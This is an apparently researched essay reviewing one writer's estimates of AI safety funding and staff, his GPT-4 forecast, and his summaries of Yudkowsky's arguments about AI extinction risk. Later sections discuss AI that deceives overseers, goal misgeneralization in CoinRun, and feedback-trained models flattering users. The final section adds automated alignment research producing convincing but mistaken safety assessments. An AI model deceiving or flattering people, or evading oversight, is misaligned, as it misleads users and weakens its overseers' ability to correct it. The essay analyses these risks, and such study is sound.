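Even a small share of one British grant could change McAleese's estimate substantially. In 2022 the government's research funder announced £117 million (about $150 million) to train at least 500 doctoral students in AI, on subjects ranging from farming to trustworthy AI. If one student in twenty worked on safety, their share would be $7.5 million, or almost $1.9 million a year over four years. That is more than his best guess for the whole world.

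Some of the NSF money may also be double-counted in Open Philanthropy's row, because Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the programme's $20 million over two years.

In the 2023 version, McAleese estimated funding from outside the three main funds at about $45 million: $32 million from companies, $11 million from academia, $1 million from individual donors, and $1 million from members of Giving What We Can, who pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Including the main funds, the total for 2023 was roughly $125 million.

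### Readers' tables and objections

A LessWrong reader found the presentation confusing and made a table projecting how much each source might give in 2024. The reader first put the total at $169 million, but someone else pointed out that the rows added up to $189 million. The table included company safety teams and the British government's new AI taskforce. McAleese later went through the actual grants for 2024 and posted his own table, which left out both.

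| Source | Reader's projection for 2024 | McAleese's later count |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $80M | $63.6M |
| AI companies' own teams | $30M | not counted |
| Future of Life Institute | $30M | $5M |
| Jaan Tallinn / SFF | $20M | $13.2M |
| UK taskforce | $20M | not counted |
| National Science Foundation | $5M | $10M |
| LTFF | $2M | $4M |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | not counted | $9.9M |
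| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | not counted | $3M |
| Others | $2M | $2.5M |
| Total | $189M | $111.2M |

Without the companies and the taskforce, the projection falls to $139 million, and the Future of Life Institute accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap. The institute received $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, and the projection was based on the assumption that it could turn this into $300 million and spend that over ten years. A commenter rightly doubted that it would spend close to $30 million in 2024. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of funders by a crowdfunding platform, lists only $7.08 million of grants from the institute for 2025.

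McAleese's 2024 figure for SFF is probably much too low. He started from a total of $19.86 million for all of SFF's grants that year, but SFF's chart, as reported by Manifund, shows $41 million. His figures show SFF's AI safety grants falling by more than half between 2023 and 2024, while SFF's chart shows its total giving rising from $33 million to $41 million.

Another reader asked why McAleese had left out Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. He replied that it was a smaller funder and that much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. Leaving it out may also have been a mistake. Longview directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, which it said was more than twice its 2024 figure. Its 2024 total could therefore have been close to $30 million, although some of that may overlap with Open Philanthropy's total.

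Readers also objected to his definition of AI safety. His opening sentence describes it as preventing negative outcomes from AI and making sure AI benefits humanity. One reader called this "a bad definition" and wanted to reserve the term for technical research and the work that supports it, and to call activism, policy, cybersecurity and the rest "AI risk mitigation". The criticism of the opening sentence is fair, but McAleese used a narrower definition when he counted. He said he was counting "research" but included grants to groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the reader's definition would still give a smaller total.

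A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum worried instead that McAleese's count was too narrow, since work on unemployment, autonomous weapons or political deepfakes might reduce the instability that makes a catastrophe more likely. McAleese replied that such problems are more visible and so less neglected, and that he gave existential risk far more weight. He acknowledged that this weighting depends partly on how much one values the long-term future. His reasons explain why he left this work out, but they don't show how much of it reduces the risk of catastrophe.

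### Is talent, money or leadership scarce?

McAleese also thought that what was holding the field back depended on how good a researcher has to be to count as talented, because a higher standard makes talent scarcer relative to money.

80,000 Hours had argued that the field was limited more by talent than by funding, since a charity can raise money quickly but training a researcher takes years. McAleese replied that money also pays for training, so a shortage of talent may result from a shortage of funds. The reverse can also happen, when donors hold back because they see few promising projects.

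He then suggested that leadership might be the limiting factor. The MATS training programme had 460 applicants in summer 2023, accepted about 60, and cost less than $1 million. He concluded that there seemed to be enough applicants and money, and that the shortage was of people who could mentor researchers or start such a programme. The number of applicants is weak evidence for this, because it doesn't show how many of the roughly 400 people turned away would have done useful research.

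McAleese proposed asking whether the field would gain more from one extra talented person or from that person's salary, say $100,000. If the salary would help more, money is scarce. He didn't answer the question directly, but concluded that all three were limits to some extent.

A May 2026 review of hiring evidence supports his guess about mentors. Training programmes were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 junior researchers that year, although many accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. Employers lacked senior researchers, especially people who could manage others. The result of McAleese's test would therefore depend on the person being considered. An organization short of mentors might well choose $100,000 over another beginner, but would probably give up much more than that for an experienced research manager.

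The same review found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, and only anecdotes about a shortage of leaders. It did find a shortage of grantmakers, which McAleese hadn't considered. It reported that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were deciding on AI safety grants, and that some good projects went unfunded because nobody had time to assess them. These findings warrant some caution because the reviewer had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on posts by MATS staff and by grantmakers at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025).

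Funding can also be scarcer for some kinds of work than for others. A recommender for SFF wrote that Moskovitz's foundation had stopped funding several categories, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and outreach to high schools. But lukeprog, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, said in *lukeprog's quick takes* that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre policy work on catastrophic AI risk. He said his team had searched for years and found few projects good enough.

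### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The sums have grown enormously since McAleese's last revision. Manifund published these estimates on 1 November 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
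| SFF | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| LTFF and its successor | $1.2M | $4M |

Coefficient's $409 million is more than six times what McAleese counted for it in 2024, but part of the increase comes from a broader definition. The figure combines $324 million from its fund for AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The $324 million alone is five times McAleese's 2024 figure, so most of the growth is probably real. The $1 billion that Coefficient plans to allocate in 2026 is also for catastrophic risks of all kinds. By November of that year, its database showed about $287 million from the two funds, and it had announced at least $240 million in grants that weren't in the database, including $160 million to an organization called Resolution.

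The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain. The foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. Its programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, some of which McAleese would have excluded. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, also funds animal welfare, and its "up to $100 million" covers all its focus areas. Astralis, which pools money from donors in several countries, had raised over $60 million towards its target by August.

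Adding up the table would count some money twice. The LTFF closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left and is sending most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new process in which several donors fund projects together, so that money is in both rows. Tallinn and Moskovitz are also funding Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz also joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) as a second donor in 2026, and is providing $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. For Epoch AI, SFF lists $542,000 from Moskovitz and $104,000 from Tallinn. The field has more funds than in 2023, but the number of independent donors has grown less than the table suggests.

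The sources of small grants have also changed. The LTFF used to make 100 to 200 grants a year but made only 20 in 2025. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact, a training organization, had made 1,181 quick grants averaging about $3,000 and 95 career-change grants averaging about $59,000. The individuals McAleese was trying to help are now more likely to get money from BlueDot than from the LTFF, which he recommended.

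## His GPT-4 forecast and his summaries of the alignment problem

McAleese's forecast of GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to the language model GPT-3, was easier to check than his headcounts and funding totals. He published *GPT-4 Predictions* on 17 February 2023, and OpenAI released the model 25 days later. Within three days of the release, he assessed his predictions in *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*. OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, so he was estimating facts that the company already knew but had not made public.

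### From chips to an exam score

McAleese began with computing power, which he considered the main limit on a model's performance. He assumed that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each doing 160 trillion operations a second, for one to six months. He multiplied these ranges in Squiggle, a tool for calculating with uncertain numbers. The median result was 5.63 × 10²⁴ operations, about 18 times GPT-3's total. The middle half of the results ran from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴.

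To get from computing power to quality, he used a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of training data. DeepMind had published this one in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

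McAleese gave GPT-4 the same 175 billion parameters as GPT-3, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it would not be much bigger. DeepMind's results implied that a model of that size should train on about 4 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as GPT-3. The formula then gives:

- GPT-3: 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002
- GPT-4: 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.122 = 1.873

All of the predicted improvement comes from the extra data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so these inputs need only 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, three quarters of his median estimate. Using the remaining operations to train on more text would have raised his final forecast by almost two percentage points.

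The last step was to convert the loss into a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language models in many academic subjects. McAleese plotted the scores of five earlier models against their calculated losses and fitted a straight line. On this line, each 0.01 reduction in loss adds about two percentage points, and a loss of 1.873 gives a score of 78.9%, though the retrospective gives his forecast as 79.4%. The record at the time was 75.2%.

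The line is fitted to only five models, and they don't lie very close to it. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher have almost the same calculated loss, 2.002 and 1.993, but GPT-3 scored 43.9% and Gopher 60.0%. The relationship also can't stay linear down to the minimum loss of 1.69, where the line gives a score of 116%.

### How close he came

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Release | around May 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
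| Training operations | 5.63 × 10²⁴ | about 2.2 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| Training time | 1–6 months | about 4–7 months |
| Input | text only | text and images |
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 or 32,768 tokens, depending on the version |
| MMLU | 79.4% | 86.4% |

Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power is about four times McAleese's median. If his ranges were 90% intervals, as Squiggle treats them, his forecast gave only about a 5% chance of a result that high. Readers commenting on the original forecast had suggested that OpenAI could have used more than 15,000 chips. The mistake about images came from Altman, who had told a meetup that GPT-4 would be text-only.

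McAleese thought he might have underestimated the exam score because he had ignored advances in algorithms. But his low compute estimate is enough to explain the error. With Epoch AI's compute figure, his formula and fitted line give a score of about 86% to 88%, depending on how OpenAI divided the compute between parameters and data. Such close agreement with the actual score is partly luck, because the line was fitted to five models. Still, his guess about the chips seems to have been the weakest part of the forecast.

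He calculated the error in his MMLU forecast as 8.1%, from (86.4 − 79.4) / 86.4, and called this "fairly accurate". A reader thought he should compare wrong answers instead. McAleese had predicted that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, and it got 13.6% wrong, so his forecast was about 50% more errors than occurred. He replied that he was using the standard formula for percentage error, and later added that students with 91% and 99% would both get an A. Someone replied that 99% and 99.99999% of flights landing safely are also close as percentages, but the lower figure would mean a couple of dozen crashes an hour.

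Counting wrong answers is more informative when scores are near 100%, but neither measure shows whether McAleese did better than an obvious guess. A guess that GPT-4 would match the existing record would have been 13% off by his measure. He predicted a gain of 4.2 points over that record, and the actual gain was 11.2. Leading models have since passed the 89.8% he listed for human experts, so MMLU is now of little use for comparing them.

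McAleese also believed that his forecast of GPT-4's loss, 1.87, was fairly accurate, because he put the actual loss at 1.85. But he had inferred the 1.85 by refitting the data for the same five models to predict loss from MMLU and entering GPT-4's score. On his line, a miss of seven points on MMLU corresponds to only about 0.03 of loss, so the two losses were bound to look close, and the 1.85 can't confirm his forecast.

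He found one loss that OpenAI had published, 1.2 bits per word on its own computer code, and converted it to 1.73 nats, the unit his formula uses. The correct conversion is 0.83 nats, and a loss on code isn't comparable with one on general text anyway.

He concluded that a forecast is more likely to be right if it is short-term, narrowly defined and based on simple quantitative methods that have worked before. He expected that forecasting AI capabilities accurately more than five years ahead would be much harder and perhaps impossible. This is sensible advice, but one forecast is weak evidence for it, and his extrapolation of researcher numbers to 2030 was not short-term.

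### Rearranging Yudkowsky's list

McAleese's earliest post, *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* (June 2022), summarizes *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had just published. Yudkowsky's post is a long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. McAleese found the list longer and less organized than he would have liked, and he regrouped its points under four main headings: why people need to solve the alignment problem, why it is hard, which techniques exist, and what is wrong with the field.

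The argument starts from the claim that an AI much smarter than people would be dangerous even without a body, because it could persuade people to act for it or break into computer systems. Deciding not to build such an AI wouldn't avoid the danger, since the hardware is widespread and other organizations would continue if one stopped. Building only weak systems doesn't solve the problem either. An AI intelligent enough to cure cancer might also be intelligent enough to invent something that would cause human extinction.

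Yudkowsky thinks developers will probably get only one chance, because a misaligned AGI could kill them before they could correct it, whereas they can find and fix the faults of a weak system. Methods that work on weak systems may also fail on stronger ones. For example, training by human feedback assumes that people survive a harmful output and can mark it as bad. Cooperative behaviour, which is good evidence about a weak AI, is poor evidence about one that can deceive its overseers. If the AI's abilities grew quickly, several of these failures could happen at once. Yudkowsky would settle for less than perfection, and said he would accept a powerful AI with a "less than fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people".

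The regrouping makes the argument easier to follow and to criticize, because readers can see which steps the conclusion depends on. For instance, the claim that there is only one chance becomes much weaker if AI improves slowly enough for people to catch its failures one at a time.

But the summary covers inner alignment in a single sentence: "Outer optimization doesn't always lead to inner optimization in that direction." Few newcomers would understand this. Training rewards an AI for its behaviour, so the AI may acquire a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but isn't the one its developers intended. Without that explanation, readers can see why a hostile AI would be hard to stop, but less clearly why training would produce one.

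One reader wanted a version suitable for technology executives and military leaders, and urged McAleese to cut the section on the "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for a drastic step that would prevent anyone from building a dangerous AGI later. McAleese kept the section because he considered it a key part of the original, but removed the example, "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the chips that AI runs on. He now describes a pivotal act as a difficult action that significantly reduces existential risk, which could also describe a treaty. The edited version is more diplomatic, but it doesn't show readers how aggressive the original example was.

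Yudkowsky also argued that most safety researchers work on problems that are easy enough to make progress on, and that nobody can tell whether their research reduces the risk. He doubted that paying geniuses from other fields millions of dollars would help, because they wouldn't know good work from bad. Three months later, McAleese published his first headcount, which rests on the assumption that an extra researcher has some value. If Yudkowsky was right, the number of researchers is a very poor measure of progress.

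### The case for and against the book

McAleese summarized the argument again in January 2026, this time with the objections. His *IABIED Book Review* covers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence (AI vastly more intelligent than humans) with anything like current methods would kill everyone. McAleese divided their case into four claims: general intelligence is extremely powerful, superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, aligning it is extremely difficult, and a misaligned superintelligence would cause human extinction. He examined only the third and assumed the others, because he had seen no high-quality counterarguments to them.

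One reader questioned the claim about extinction, pointing out that humans are far more intelligent than mushrooms but haven't wiped them out. The example isn't very reassuring, because humans have driven many other species extinct without meaning to.

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is difficult partly because human values are a tiny fraction of the goals an AI could have. McAleese used a lottery to explain their confidence: nobody knows which number will win, but anyone holding a ticket can be confident of losing. Critics reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't work. Most of the ways a large network could fit its training data would fail on new data, yet trained networks usually do well on it because training favours some solutions over others. Language models also learn from huge amounts of text that expresses human values. McAleese wasn't sure how relevant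 the comparison with neural networks was. It shows that counting possible goals isn't enough without knowing which ones training favours, but leaves open whether those are the goals people want.

The book's other main argument about training concerns inner alignment, which McAleese now explained at length. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things like sweet food and sex, and they now enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. McAleese added an experiment that he said wasn't in the book. Researchers trained an AI on a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. Reaching the end and collecting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the training data didn't distinguish between the two goals.

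Critics say evolution is a poor comparison for AI training because it can change only the genome, while training adjusts every parameter directly. They think a person learning values over a lifetime is a better comparison. McAleese thought evolution was still relevant because developers often train a model in two stages, first fitting a reward function to people's preferences and then training the model to score well on it. Similarly, evolution set the brain's rewards, and people learn from those rewards during their lives. The comparison is limited because developers can examine the resulting model and change the reward function before the next training run.

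One reader gave a more worrying reply, arguing that CoinRun was the wrong example because in practice the unintended goal often earns a better training score than the intended one, due to small, unnoticed biases in the data. For example, human feedback turned out to reward agreeableness more than sincerity, and the resulting models flattered their users. McAleese cited a 2018 OpenAI paper showing that training on more varied levels makes game-playing AIs generalize better. That solves the CoinRun problem, but extra data with the same bias would only reinforce the wrong goal.

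Yudkowsky and Soares also compare alignment to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers, where a single mistake can be disastrous and often can't be undone. One critic replied that neural networks are much less fragile than rockets. Engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, and larger models tend to be more robust. But this shows only that a model keeps working after damage, not that it has the right goals.

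Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected more broadly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on parables and untestable theory, and that the strange behaviour it cites from current AI systems looks human rather than alien. They have a stake in the dispute, since they say critics of their work believe it will destroy the world. McAleese found the good behaviour of current language models "compelling and concrete" evidence that alignment might be manageable, but thought aligning a superintelligence could be vastly harder.

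After summarizing the book, he was confident that its main arguments were true. After writing up the objections, he was much less sure, but in the end he found the book "somewhat more convincing". He recommended assigning probabilities to different outcomes and choosing actions that would be useful in many of them, such as safety research and international cooperation. He told a reader that the conclusion was probably the weakest part of the review. He had tried having Google's Gemini write it, but found the result too optimistic.

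A LessWrong moderator praised the review but regretted that it left out critics who agree with much of the book, such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris recommended the book to general readers, though he was not persuaded by its thesis. He expects that before superintelligence arrives, the world will have much more powerful AI than today's and researchers will have much more experience with AIs causing unintended harm. This is a serious challenge to the idea that there will be only one chance, and a better test of the book than some of the objections McAleese chose. But it leaves open whether lessons from those weaker systems would apply to a superintelligence.

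### If AI does the research

McAleese also helped write Arb Research's reviews of technical AI safety for 2024 and 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links by research agenda, and its nine authors spent about two hours on each entry. Its staff estimates can be very wide, such as 2 to 20 FTEs for research on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The same people can also appear under several agendas, so adding up the estimates would not check McAleese's count of 604 technical FTEs. A reader from the company AE Studio found that the entry on its work gave three outputs apparently invented titles and listed a critique that didn't seem to exist. The reader suspected that a language model had produced these errors.

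The bigger problem for any headcount is that AI may do much of the research itself. In *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023), McAleese examined OpenAI's plan to build an AI that could do alignment research. Developers would have to align this AI before they could trust it to help. McAleese thought they might start with a weak system aligned by existing methods, use it to help align a stronger one, and repeat the process. This would work only if the automated researcher were easier to align than a superintelligence. He thought it probably would be, because its goal is narrower, but warned that an AI good enough to do the work might also be able to deceive its overseers. He deferred to a prediction market that gave OpenAI's team a 14% chance of solving alignment within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

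McAleese estimated how much AI could speed up research using Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the work goes 1 / (1 − p) times as fast, so automating 90% of research would make it 10 times as fast. Jan Leike, who led alignment at OpenAI, had talked of thousands of years' worth of work every week. Even one thousand years a week would require automating about 99.998% of the work. McAleese thought a more realistic case was an AI that wrote papers for people to check. If a paper took 100 hours to write by hand and one hour to check, research would go 100 times as fast.

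By this formula, automating 90% of the work would let the 604 technical researchers do as much as about 6,000, and automating 95% as much as about 12,000. Leaving a hundred people out of the count would change these totals far less than misjudging how much of the work AI could do.

But this assumes that people can reliably check the AI's work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that automated research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the AI wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith was most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and suggested using it to help automate the rest safely. For other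 work, research capacity would depend heavily on how many people can recognize a convincing mistake, and McAleese's tables don't count those people separately.
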